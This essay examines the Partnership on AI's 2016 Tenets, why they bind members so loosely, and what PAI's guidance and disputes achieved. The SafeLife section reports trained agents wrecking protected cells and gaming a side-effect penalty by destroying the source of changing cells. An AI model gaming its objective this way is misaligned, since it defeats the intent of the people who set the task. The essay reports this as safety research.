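# The Partnership on AI's founding Tenets (2016) and their limits as self-regulation

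## What do the Tenets say, and who agreed to them?

Several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit organisation, in September 2016 to study the effects of artificial intelligence and recommend good practice to the people who build and use it. Universities, charities, news organisations and many other firms have since joined. Members share eight short statements, called the Tenets, on how AI research and development should go, which total about 300 words. They predate the many AI principles that professional bodies, governments and companies issued in 2017 and 2018.

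### The founding

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016 in New York. Google brought in DeepMind, the London AI laboratory it had bought in 2014, so some accounts count five founders and others six. Researchers led the project, with Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory at Redmond, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, as the first co-chairs. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) names the others as Francesca Rossi of IBM, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, Greg Corrado of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook.

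In their press release, published in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies promised to advance public understanding of AI, conduct research, recommend best practices and publish the research under an open licence. Companies and outsiders would hold equal numbers of board seats. PAI did not intend to lobby governments. Each founder would contribute money and research resources. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* describes the money only as an undisclosed sum over multiple years.

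Apple joined on 27 January 2017. PAI counted it as a founding member because it had collaborated with the group since before the launch, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially named as founding member of Partnership for AI*. PAI named its full board the same day, in an announcement that MacDailyNews (2017) quoted. The board had six company representatives and six people from other organizations, all with equal votes. The other organizations were the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation, the University of California at Berkeley, the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a scientific society for AI researchers, and OpenAI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, but it was also building AI, so not all six were clearly outside the industry.

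PAI's bylaws still require the even split, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude, which is supposed to keep companies from dictating results. Organisations apply to join, the board approves or refuses them, and companies that are admitted make an annual contribution. The procedure described on that page does not include checking an applicant's conduct against the Tenets. Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

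An industry regulates itself when it writes its own rules and handles any enforcement itself. Defenders of self-regulation argue that engineers understand a new technology sooner than legislators do. The worry is that companies will write rules that are easy for them to follow.

PAI started out close to self-policing, but its founders ruled out enforcing the Tenets they had written. Some weeks before the launch, a New York Times article, available from Stanford University as *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, described companies that were uneasy about regulators and wanted a framework for a "self-policing organization". On launch day, co-chairs Horvitz and Suleyman told journalists that PAI was not a regulator and would not impose sanctions on a company that violated its ethics, according to Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft created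 a partnership to make AI*. Guruduth Banavar, an IBM vice president, acknowledged in WRVO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the group's work would not stop rogue uses of AI.

### The text and its date

The table below sorts the Tenets by their main verbs into beliefs, efforts and results. Beliefs state what members think, efforts are things members will try to do, and results are outcomes that either happen or do not. Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement.

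| Tenet | Content in brief | Belief, effort or result | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI that benefits and empowers as many people as possible | Effort ("will seek to ensure") | Members |
| 2 | Educating and listening to the public, and asking for feedback on PAI's focus | Effort | Mainly PAI itself |
| 3 | Open research and dialogue on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications | Effort ("are committed to") | Members and PAI |
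| 4 | AI research and development that is accountable to many stakeholders | Belief | Nobody in particular |
| 5 | Engagement with business stakeholders, and representation for them | Result, as far as representation goes | PAI itself |
| 6 | Maximising AI's benefits and addressing its challenges, by the five means below | Effort ("will work to") | Members |
| 6.1 | Privacy and security of individuals | Effort ("working to protect") | Members |
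| 6.2 | Understanding and respect for the interests of everyone AI may affect | Effort ("striving") | Members |
| 6.3 | Socially responsible research and engineering communities | Effort ("working to ensure") | Members, on behalf of a whole profession |
| 6.4 | Robust, reliable and trustworthy technology within secure constraints | Result by its own verb ("ensuring"), effort when read with the opening of Tenet 6 | Members, for no particular system |
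| 6.5 | Opposition to AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, and promotion of safeguards | Effort ("opposing", "promoting") | Members |
| 7 | AI systems that people can understand and interpret | Belief | Nobody in particular |
| 8 | Cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers | Effort ("strive") | Members |

The only clear result the Tenets promise is representation for business, in Tenet 5. PAI easily met this commitment. In May 2017, it announced that eBay, Intel, Sony and five other companies had joined, along with fourteen nonprofits. The words "safety", "fairness", "bias" and "jobs" do not appear in the Tenets, although the launch press release listed fairness among the subjects for research.

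The Tenets were published in 2016. Quartz printed all eight on the day PAI launched, and five days later McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016) described them on PAI's website. However, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, place their publication in 2018, and Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, cites PAI's principles under the same year.

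The tenets in the launch version and in Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, a later page on its site, differ only in the spelling of "dialog", which became "dialogue". PAI did rewrite the sentence that introduces them. In 2016 it read "The Partnership on AI shares the following tenets", and a copy from April 2017, Institute for Exponential Growth's *Partnership on AI* (2017), still has that wording. The later version reads "Our members believe in and endeavor to uphold the following tenets", which makes it clearer who has agreed to the list. It also applies "endeavor" to every statement, including the ones with firmer verbs.

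The Tenets have since become harder to find. The current version of Partnership on AI's *About Us* lists a mission, a vision and four values (justice, trust, respect and compassion), but not the eight Tenets. Its March 2026 annual report still refers to "the tenets that guide us".

Some of the Tenets' softness probably comes from the drafting. Horvitz told Xconomy that, as drafts were exchanged, there seemed to be "some legal review going on" at other companies about what the words might mean for business. He added that nobody felt the final wording was a compromise. The companies had presumably not promised much if they could check their exposure and find nothing to give up.

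### What the wording commits members to

The most demanding word in the Tenets is "accountable", which appears in Tenet 4 as part of a statement of belief. A company is accountable when somebody can demand an explanation from it and act if the explanation is poor. Tenet 4 gives nobody that power. Its "broad range of stakeholders" could mean shareholders as easily as patients whom a diagnostic system has misjudged. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark noted that PAI's website separated experts, whose guidance PAI would seek, from other stakeholders such as users and affected industries. They summarised the distinction as "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." This is a little harsh, since PAI had a civil liberties group on its board, but a board seat carried no authority over any company's products.

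Tenet 7 is also a belief, and its last words, "for purposes of explaining the technology", narrow it. Describing how a credit-scoring model works in general is much easier than telling one applicant why the model turned her down, which is probably what she would rather know. Horvitz admitted at the launch that AI systems' ability to make inferences was far ahead of methods for explaining them, so a belief may have been all the founders could honestly offer. A committee of the UK House of Lords took a stricter position, calling it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that, taken literally, this would bar a program that diagnoses disease more accurately than doctors but cannot give its reasons. Tenet 7 contains no guidance on such conflicts between accuracy and explanation.

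Tenet 3 commits members to open research and dialogue on the *implications* of AI. A company can keep its models, training data and test results secret and still comply, provided it takes part in public discussion of AI's effects on society. PAI made a more concrete commitment about its own work on its first website, which is copied in Ciencia en Canoa's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It promised to make its actions public, including "much of" its discussions, meetings and results.

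Tenet 8 is about cooperation among scientists and engineers. This had some value for direct competitors, and Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote of breaking down barriers between the companies' AI teams. Such cooperation would matter a great deal for safety if it meant warning a rival about a dangerous flaw or agreeing not to rush a release, but Tenet 8 includes neither. Under the more specific Asilomar AI Principles, a list from January 2017 that Clarke (2019) reprints in *Principles for AI*, teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards.

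Under Tenet 6.5, the closest to a prohibition, members oppose the development and use of AI that "would violate international conventions or human rights". domain-b's *Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM join hands on AI* (2016) misquoted this as "conventions on human rights", which narrows the clause, because the actual text makes human rights a separate ground from treaties. But the article rightly notes that although the clause seems to cover automated weapons and surveillance, it was unclear how PAI would compel a member to refuse defence contracts or stay out of AI-based policing. The word "oppose" is also ambiguous, since a company can oppose a use by refusing to build for it, or by signing a statement against it while continuing to sell the technology. The founders also did not say who decides whether a violation has taken place, and a firm that sells face recognition to the police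 is unlikely to rule that its own sales violate human rights.

### Robust and secure AI: a worked example

In Tenet 6.4, members commit to addressing AI's challenges by "ensuring" that research and technology are robust, reliable and trustworthy, and that they operate "within secure constraints". "Robust" usually means that a system keeps working when conditions differ from what its makers expected. The Tenets don't define any of these terms, and robustness comes in degrees.

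In an invented case, a company has built a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The chatbot fails 20 of the company's 1,000 safety tests, or 2%. Should the company release it?

A cautious manager could cite Tenet 6.4 to argue that a system which gives dangerous advice once in fifty tests is not reliable. A colleague who wants to go ahead could cite the same Tenet and reply that 98% is better than last year's version, that the failures came from odd questions, and that the engineers have worked hard on them. If the company went ahead and someone was harmed, an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken its word, because "work to" and "endeavor" require only an effort, which the company made.

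A checkable rule, again with invented numbers, might bar members from releasing a medical chatbot that fails more than 0.5% of an agreed set of tests. A laboratory with no financial tie to the member would run the tests and publish the results at least 30 days before release. If the member released a failing chatbot anyway, PAI would suspend the member for a year and announce the reason. The company in the example is at four times the threshold, so it would have to fix at least 15 of the 20 failures and have the chatbot retested before release, or be suspended. Unlike Tenet 6.4, this rule specifies a threshold, a tester, a deadline and a consequence.

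The rule might still be a bad one. A limit of half a percent could be far too lax if the failures are fatal, and a company could train its chatbot to pass the agreed tests and little else. But critics could point to the number and argue for a better one, which they can't do with "robust" because it sets no specific limit.

In fairness to the drafters, no single threshold could work for chatbots, cars and cancer scans, so precise rules would have had to differ by field. Horvitz made a similar point in 2016, when he described AI as a collection of technologies that each raise their own questions.

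### The thematic pillars

PAI did have a division into fields. It called them thematic pillars, and an older version of Partnership on AI's *About Us* lists six:

- Safety-Critical AI
- Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI
- AI, Labor, and the Economy
- Collaborations Between People and AI Systems
- Social and Societal Influences of AI
- AI and Social Good

Data & Society, a research institute that joined in May 2017, listed a seventh, "Special Initiatives".

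A pillar is a subject for PAI to study, while a Tenet is a statement about what members believe or will try to do. Fairness and jobs each have a pillar, but the Tenets leave them out. A company cannot violate a pillar because a pillar does not commit it to anything.

Safety-Critical AI covered uses in which a mistake can injure or kill, with healthcare and transport as the main examples. PAI's description of it is firmer on safety than any Tenet. It says that where AI tools supplement or replace human decisions, "we must be sure that they are safe". But PAI then promised only studies and best practices. The working group's charter, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), added attacks on deployed systems, computer security and ways to measure safety. It also raised questions that anyone writing the chatbot rule would need to settle, including who defines "safe", what would count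 as sufficient measurement, and what role certification might play. The charter listed benchmarks, datasets and test environments among the group's possible products, so the group could have built the agreed set of tests. However, the charter includes no power to make a member use them.

### Two scholarly readings

Greene and colleagues compared PAI's statements with six other sets of values, including those of OpenAI, the Montreal and Toronto Declarations, and an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment. They used frame analysis, which examines what a text makes prominent and what it leaves out. The lead author marked up recurring themes, and the other two reviewed them. The only red line they found in PAI's material, meaning a use that a pledge rules out altogether, was Tenet 6.5. Everything else fell under what they call "better building", the assumption that the answer to a harmful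 system is a better-designed one. None of the seven statements offered "not building" as a real alternative. The Toronto Declaration came closest, saying that companies should *consider* not deploying a system whose risks to rights are too high.

The paper interprets how seven documents frame the debate and offers no evidence on what the companies went on to do. Its sample stops in May 2018, just before Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The paper describes PAI's text well, and if anything "red line" is generous, given how little "opposing" requires. Luke Stark, who wrote the paper with two others, worked at Microsoft Research, so the criticism came partly from inside a founding company.

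Clarke's assessment looks harsher but is less informative. Clarke, a consultant, drew up 50 principles for responsible AI from 30 earlier documents and counted how many were "at least modestly reflected" in each of 22 texts. PAI's Tenets scored 5, the same as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Google's 2018 principles scored 7, and the European Parliament's recommendations on robotics scored 16.

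But Clarke reprints and scores PAI's description of its six pillars, as of April 2018, so the figure of 5 is not a score for the Tenets. The Tenets might have earned points that the pillars missed, because they contain undertakings on privacy and human rights, which the pillars mention only as things that AI might affect. They might also have lost points, because they contain nothing on fairness or jobs.

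Hagendorff's comparison of 21 guidelines seems to have a similar problem. Hagendorff credits PAI with 8 of 22 issues, in a text of 1,481 words, roughly five times the length of the Tenets. The 8 include fairness and the future of employment, which the Tenets omit, but not explainability, the subject of Tenet 7. Counts of this kind also measure only breadth. A document could touch on all 50 of Clarke's principles and still bind nobody, and Clarke's introduction describes the collected texts as imposing "no actual obligations" on any organisation.

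## What has the Partnership done to carry them out?

PAI carries out the Tenets mainly by writing guidance, which its members can follow or ignore. According to PAI's *How We Work*, partners and invited experts meet in steering committees and workshops, PAI develops recommendations from the discussions, and it then looks for organisations willing to try them. One of PAI's criteria for choosing a subject is whether partners might adopt the recommendations. That is sensible for a body that cannot enforce them, though it probably steers PAI away from subjects on which companies do not want to change their practices.

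An organisation can test the guidance by joining a pilot, in which it reviews its own practices, picks the systems it wants to improve and reports on the results. *Progress Through Partnership*, Partnership on AI's timeline of its first ten years, lists three pilots in 2022 of ABOUT ML, its guidance on documenting machine-learning systems. The participants were the United Nations' humanitarian coordination office, the software company Intuit, and Biologit, none of which was a founding company.

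No one checks members' conduct against the Tenets at any point in this process. PAI's public pages on its governance and working methods describe no monitoring of members, no way for outsiders to complain about them, and no procedure for expelling them. The bylaws could contain an expulsion clause, but a sanction that PAI does not publicise would hardly deter anyone. PAI claims that its community "makes us all accountable for achieving intended results", but does not explain who is accountable to whom.

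If PAI expelled a company, it would also lose that company's yearly contribution. PAI treats companies' main contributions as unrestricted gifts so that no company can pay for a particular study. This protects individual projects but does not remove the financial reason to avoid expelling a company.

### SafeLife

The Safety-Critical AI pillar most closely matches Tenet 6.4, on robust and reliable technology. Its working group first met in May 2018 at Microsoft's offices in San Francisco, according to Partnership on AI's *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco* (2018). Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, co-chaired it with Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft.

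In December 2019 PAI released SafeLife, a test environment that Carroll Wainwright and Eckersley presented in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It measures side effects, the damage an AI system does while completing its task. For example, a robot fetching coffee should not step on the cat, but its designers cannot list everything it should avoid.

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife on Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of living and dead cells. A living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. The agent earns points by building patterns on marked squares or removing red cells. It earns nothing for disturbing green and yellow cells, and a safe agent would leave them alone.

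SafeLife grades the agent separately on its points and its side effects. A small disturbance can keep spreading, so the software keeps running the grid after the agent has finished and averages the grid's state over a series of steps, as *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains.

In Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife*, researchers trained the first agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and graded them on 100 fixed levels for each of five tasks. Agents trained only for points did a lot of damage. One cleared away green patterns to make room for its own. Another learned that the easiest way to remove red cells was to disrupt all the cells.

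The researchers then tried a deliberately crude method, penalizing the agent whenever a cell changed from its starting state. On boards where nothing moved by itself, the agent that removed red cells now spared the green ones, although it worked more slowly and missed some red cells. The agent that built patterns became so cautious that it wandered around without finishing.

The penalty backfired on boards that changed by themselves. If a yellow pattern changed 30 cells while the agent stood still, for example, all 30 counted against the agent. The agent could therefore improve its score by destroying the source of the yellow cells, and after training it did. In maze levels, even a slight penalty left agents unable to find the exit and made them hardly any safer.

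Other researchers have used SafeLife. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used it to test a method that rewards an agent for preserving its ability to pursue another goal. Researchers had previously tried this method only in toy environments, while SafeLife has randomly generated levels with many possible side effects. The SARL researchers used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate "safety agent" that could work across tasks.

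PAI opened a public ranking of results in October 2020 and announced it in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* (2020), the latest post on its *SafeLife* page. PAI had hoped to extend the tests to other safety problems, including how agents cope with unfamiliar conditions.

SafeLife contributed to research but put little pressure on companies. It tests training methods in a simulated grid world, so a good score would not show that a chatbot or a self-driving car is safe. PAI did not set a passing score, and its accounts of the project do not mention any member using SafeLife to decide whether to release a product.

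### From incident reports to AI agents

PAI's later safety work moved from test environments to records and guidance. In 2020 it supported the launch of the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. The database gives outsiders evidence of what goes wrong, which the Tenets cannot provide. PAI does not describe any requirement for members to report their own failures to the database.

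In 2021 PAI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a white paper with six recommendations for anticipating harm when researchers publish their work. According to PAI, the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* endorsed the recommendations in an editorial. The paper addresses a conflict missing from the Tenets, which call for openness but do not mention that publishing a result could help someone misuse it.

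The 2023 *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is for companies that build large models that can do many tasks, such as writing text and generating images. PAI has followed it with two progress reports, so in this case, at least, it has looked at what companies do. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025), Tanjaya and Pratt examined the field's progress in answering basic questions about what people use these models for and what harm the models cause.

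The same two researchers then reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). They assessed 13 model providers on four practices, broken down into 19 activities. Smith (2026) lists the providers in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. Seven of them, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, appear in the Partnership's 2025 list of partners, while the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, do not.

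PAI's published summary grades the 13 companies in two groups, "practice leaders" and "the rest of the field", rather than individually. The leaders made significant progress in sharing information on how people use their models and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest made limited progress on reporting incidents and policy violations. PAI's page grades their progress on sharing usage information inconsistently, as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

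The findings are more critical than the grades. PAI concluded that the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of other misuse remains unknown. Providers also put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on broader safety concerns.

This is the nearest PAI has come to monitoring, but it measures what companies have made public about their models' effects. A company could publish a great deal about a harmful product and still do well. The assessment is also based on PAI's later guidance on foundation models rather than on the Tenets.

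In 2025, PAI turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. It describes *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* as a framework for deciding when it is most important to catch an agent's failures as they happen. Real-time detection matters because an agent can act before anyone has read its output. PAI's timeline lists the framework's publication but doesn't mention any company adopting it.

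### Did companies follow the guidance?

PAI itself is the main source for all three of the best-documented cases of uptake.

In 2022 Google DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on data enrichment, the work of preparing and labelling the data from which AI systems learn. PAI's timeline does not specify what DeepMind changed in pay, contracts or working conditions. If DeepMind did change its terms for buying this work, this is probably the strongest of the three cases, because such changes can cost money. DeepMind could have written its own policy, but ready-made recommendations would have saved it effort and given its staff a document to cite. Their adoption does not seem to have led to much openness across the industry. PAI's 2026 transparency report found that model providers had not published research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing.

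Meta cited the white paper on publishing research when it released OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2022, and PAI says the paper "informed" the release. The citation shows that somebody at Meta knew of the paper, but its influence is harder to establish. PAI does not identify which of the six recommendations Meta followed or what Meta would otherwise have done differently, and Meta could plausibly have released the model in the same way without the paper.

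PAI's best-documented effort is the Synthetic Media Framework, a set of recommended practices for making and sharing AI-generated or manipulated media. Ten organisations supported it at its launch in 2023. Supporters had to write case studies on how they applied it, which makes it more demanding than the Tenets. PAI published 16 case studies in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. They came from companies such as Adobe, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, broadcasters such as the BBC, and civil society groups. The report's links suggest that one of the 16 was PAI's own.

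The case studies covered consent, harmful uses and "direct disclosure", which means telling audiences, for example with a label, that media was made or altered with AI. PAI's timeline presents them as reports on "adoption" of the framework. The annual report more modestly describes supporters exploring how the practices "could be applied" to real cases. That description is safer, because the organisations wrote about themselves and a company is unlikely to volunteer its worst failure.

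Many of these companies might have started labelling AI media anyway. In 2024 people expected manipulated media to play a role in elections around the world, so the companies had their reputations to consider. An industry coalition called C2PA was also working on content provenance, the record of where a piece of media came from. PAI claims some credit for C2PA too, tracing the idea to conversations among its members at a 2019 meeting. This is again PAI's own account, but if it is right, bringing rivals together may have achieved more than the case studies did.

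The reporting requirement seems to have produced the reports it called for. By the end of 2025, 18 supporters, including Google, had submitted case studies. PAI could presumably ask every member for a similar yearly account of how it applies the Tenets, but nothing in PAI's public documents suggests that it has.

PAI can also reach companies through governments, which can give its recommendations a force they lack on their own. Several US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited its work in 2024, and in 2025 it contributed to drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But a citation in a government document does not show that PAI changed the policy, much less a company's conduct.

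### The Tenets and the plan to measure progress

The Tenets play a small part in how PAI now describes itself. The *2024 Annual Report* printed all eight but left out the five clauses of Tenet 6, including the one on opposing AI that violates human rights. The printed version therefore does not say that PAI's members oppose any use of AI. The PDF of the following year's report mentions the Tenets only in passing, and the web version, *Annual Report 2025*, does not mention them. The full text remains on PAI's old website.

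PAI grew from 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024 to more than 150 in over 20 countries by July 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). PAI also reports that companies' share of its revenue fell from 80% in 2024 to just over half in 2025. Its annual reports give percentages without a dollar total, so the fall could reflect less corporate money, more philanthropic money or both. Either way, PAI should now find it somewhat easier to take positions that a corporate member opposes.

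On 6 July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub, a website where organisations will record their actions on responsible AI and the results. A yearly report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess whether those actions are effective. Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, said that the responsible AI field has principles but lacks proof.

PAI plans to open the hub to the public in spring 2027. As of 1 November 2026, the yearly report was not among the newest items in PAI's *Resource Library*.

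PAI has not said whether the yearly report will name companies that fall short. A working group of partners and outsiders will guide its methods, which may give it some independence. But the report will draw on what organisations choose to enter in the hub, so a company can leave out unfavourable information. PAI has criticised a system by name, arguing in 2020 against the use of a risk-assessment tool called PATTERN, but PATTERN was not a member's product. PAI's published plans for the report describe an account of "where the field stands", which it could write without naming anyone.

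## Why did some members and scholars say the companies did not change?

Some of PAI's own members criticized it sharply. In 2018, researchers at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member, objected to PAI's advice on a California law about jailing people before trial. In October 2020, the digital rights group Access Now resigned. Scholars later cited both episodes to argue that PAI helps companies avoid regulation.

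### The dispute over California's risk scores

California's Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10) would have abolished cash bail, under which defendants pay to go free until trial. To help courts decide whom to keep in jail, it would also have expanded the use of risk assessment tools, statistical models that score how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The bill had passed by late 2018, when the Judicial Council of California (2018) asked for comments on rules for using the scores. The law never took effect because the bail bond industry funded a referendum that put it on hold, and voters rejected the law in November 2020.

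Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate researcher in the Media Lab's AI ethics group, described what followed in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). The account draws on internal emails, but Ochigame took part in the events and had volunteered for a group that campaigned against the tools. According to Ochigame, PAI staff asked academic members in November 2018 to contribute to a joint statement to the council. PAI described itself as "not a lobbying organization", but its staff wrote that there was "room to impact this legislation".

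PAI's statement focused on "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", on subjects such as biased data, user training, transparency and evaluation after launch. Ochigame and three colleagues objected in December. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, and they rejected the idea that technical adjustments could make the tools fair.

Their main reason was that the tools learn from records of arrests and convictions, which are poor measures of what people do. Suppose that 10 in every 100 people commit an offence in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police arrest five of the ten in one and two in the other. A tool that learns from those arrests will rate people in the first neighbourhood as two and a half times as risky as those in the second. It will predict arrests accurately, and more arrest records won't correct the error.

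One colleague warned that the draft would "validate the use" of risk scores by presenting their faults as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another wrote that no nonprofit "has any power in PAI". This was an overstatement, since nonprofits held half the board's votes, but those votes did little to help people who disagreed with a draft.

Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, privately agreed with some of this. When a hedge fund executive wrote to him proposing a self-regulatory body for search and social media companies, Ito replied that the lab had been taking part in PAI and "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms such as pretrial risk scores. The researchers urged Ito to leave PAI, and one suggested giving the money to groups doing stronger work on criminal justice, but the lab stayed. Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment.

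PAI did change its text, noting in the final version that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention "without an individualized hearing", in which a court considers the particular defendant. This partly addressed the critics' concerns, but PAI attributed the view to others and still assumed that courts would use the tools.

In PAI's defence, the legislature had already decided that courts would use risk scores, and the council was only writing the rules. Civil rights groups also worked within that process. A coalition that included the AI Now Institute (2018) sent the council comments, which The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights, Digital, Community Groups Raise Serious Concerns About California Proposed Rules* (2018) summarised as a call to modify the rules substantially. But the coalition was much blunter than PAI, warning that the rules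 could worsen racial disparities and put more people in jail. Human Rights Watch (2018), which later appeared among PAI's members, filed its own comments.

### PAI's later stands on risk tools

PAI took a firmer position four months later, in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. About 30 to 40 partner organisations suggested changes or wrote parts of it. PAI set out ten requirements for the tools and concluded that no existing tool would meet them all. Its requirements included that governments should refuse tools whose makers keep the workings secret and that defendants should be able to challenge their scores. PAI now stated as its own principle that courts should not detain anyone on a score alone, which in December it had reported only as the view of many experts.

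The report also addressed whether courts should use the tools at all. PAI recommended comparing them with other possible reforms, as well as with the current system, because a risk tool might be fairer than cash bail and still be worse than another reform. PAI presented two options without choosing between them: stop using the tools in detention decisions until their makers had fixed the problems, or try to improve them. Members could not agree on whether better tools could ever justify detaining someone without a hearing. Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the group, also recalled on his homepage that it agreed on the requirements but not on whether using such systems would ever be appropriate.

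One response to the report gives some support to the Media Lab researchers' fears. In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation and a leading backer of pretrial risk assessment, welcomed the report and agreed with its principles. If a supporter of the tools could endorse a report that found none of them good enough, the report was probably less of a threat to the tools than its findings suggest. PAI warned of a related danger, that governments might set standards that were easy to meet.

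PAI went further in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US attorney general had told federal prisons to consider a risk tool called PATTERN when choosing which prisoners to move to home confinement. Prisoners who scored above "minimum" risk would not get priority. PAI staff objected in *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* that the tool predicted rearrest, largely for minor crimes, rather than danger to the public. It also ignored health, so a young prisoner with diabetes and a record of minor offences would not get priority. PAI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse* reported that an earlier version had given the minimum score to 7% of Black men and 30% of white men.

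PAI was clearly opposing a particular use of PATTERN here, though its staff allowed that the tool might be useful for its original purpose of guiding rehabilitation programmes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a PAI member, had also joined other groups in asking prisons not to rely on the tool (*Coalition letter on the use of the PATTERN risk assessment*, 2020).

Ochigame had already pointed out that none of the major companies in PAI sold pretrial risk tools, so PAI's 2018 concession to the critics did not hurt their business. The same applies to the 2019 report and to PATTERN, which the federal government used. A better test would be a technology that member companies did sell, such as facial recognition, which Ochigame named.

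### Access Now's resignation

When Access Now joined PAI, about a year before it resigned, it said it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding rules. PAI's founders had ruled out sanctions at the launch, so Access Now was always likely to be disappointed.

In its resignation letter, Access Now said it did not find that PAI had changed the companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society groups systematically. It also saw a shrinking role for those groups within PAI. This is the judgement of one member after one year, and the letter does not name a company or give an example. Attitudes are hard to measure, but regular consultation would have been easy for PAI to demonstrate.

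The other complaint was about what a body like PAI can do. Access Now wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it accepted that PAI could not take the same position because its members' views differed so radically. PAI could not have endorsed a ban while some members opposed it, even if every company in PAI had become more responsible.

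PAI's members disagreed deeply about facial recognition. According to VentureBeat (2020), Amazon and Microsoft were among the world's best-known sellers of the technology. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported campaigns to ban it.

Companies and their critics could all belong to PAI because membership did not require them to agree. PAI noted on its papers that they did not represent the views of any particular member. The ACLU could campaign for a ban in a city where Amazon sold the technology without either of them breaking a PAI rule. The Tenets' vague clause on human rights did not settle the matter. Membership also benefited both sides. Nonprofits could talk to companies directly, and companies could hear objections early and be seen working with their critics.

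PAI published an explainer on facial recognition instead of taking a side. It held workshops from September 2019 to January 2020 with member organisations and communities affected by the technology, and released the paper with an interactive graphic (Partnership on AI, *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems*, 2020). The paper distinguishes between detection (finding a face in an image), verification (checking that people are who they claim to be) and identification (working out who someone is). It also lists questions for policymakers to ask about a system.

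These distinctions are useful, for example, to a legislator who wants to stop the police from identifying people in a crowd without also banning phones that unlock when they recognise their owner. But the explainer does not help anyone decide whether police should have the technology, the question that divided PAI's members. By the end of 2019, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, had already passed bans.

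### Terah Lyons's reply

Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, answered Access Now in an interview with VentureBeat. She said PAI was working closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour and hoped to see results over the following year. PAI had been running programmes for only two years, she said, and it took time to change industry practice "in meaningful ways" and to seek consensus among people with very different views. She said PAI had laid the groundwork and its corporate members were already making some "incremental choices" as a result.

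As one example, Lyons said that companies including Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection challenge, a competition to build software that recognises AI-manipulated video, which PAI oversaw. She also said that PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with those issues internally, but she declined to name them.

Only the deepfake example can be checked, and it is weak evidence of change. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) describes the competition as Facebook's own, with PAI helping to govern it. Letting outsiders into the project has some value, but Facebook did not have to give up a product or a customer. The fairness example concerns companies' internal practices, so it would be better evidence if it were true, but nobody outside PAI can check it without a company's name or a description of what changed. The documented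 adoptions of PAI guidance mostly came later, from 2022 onwards.

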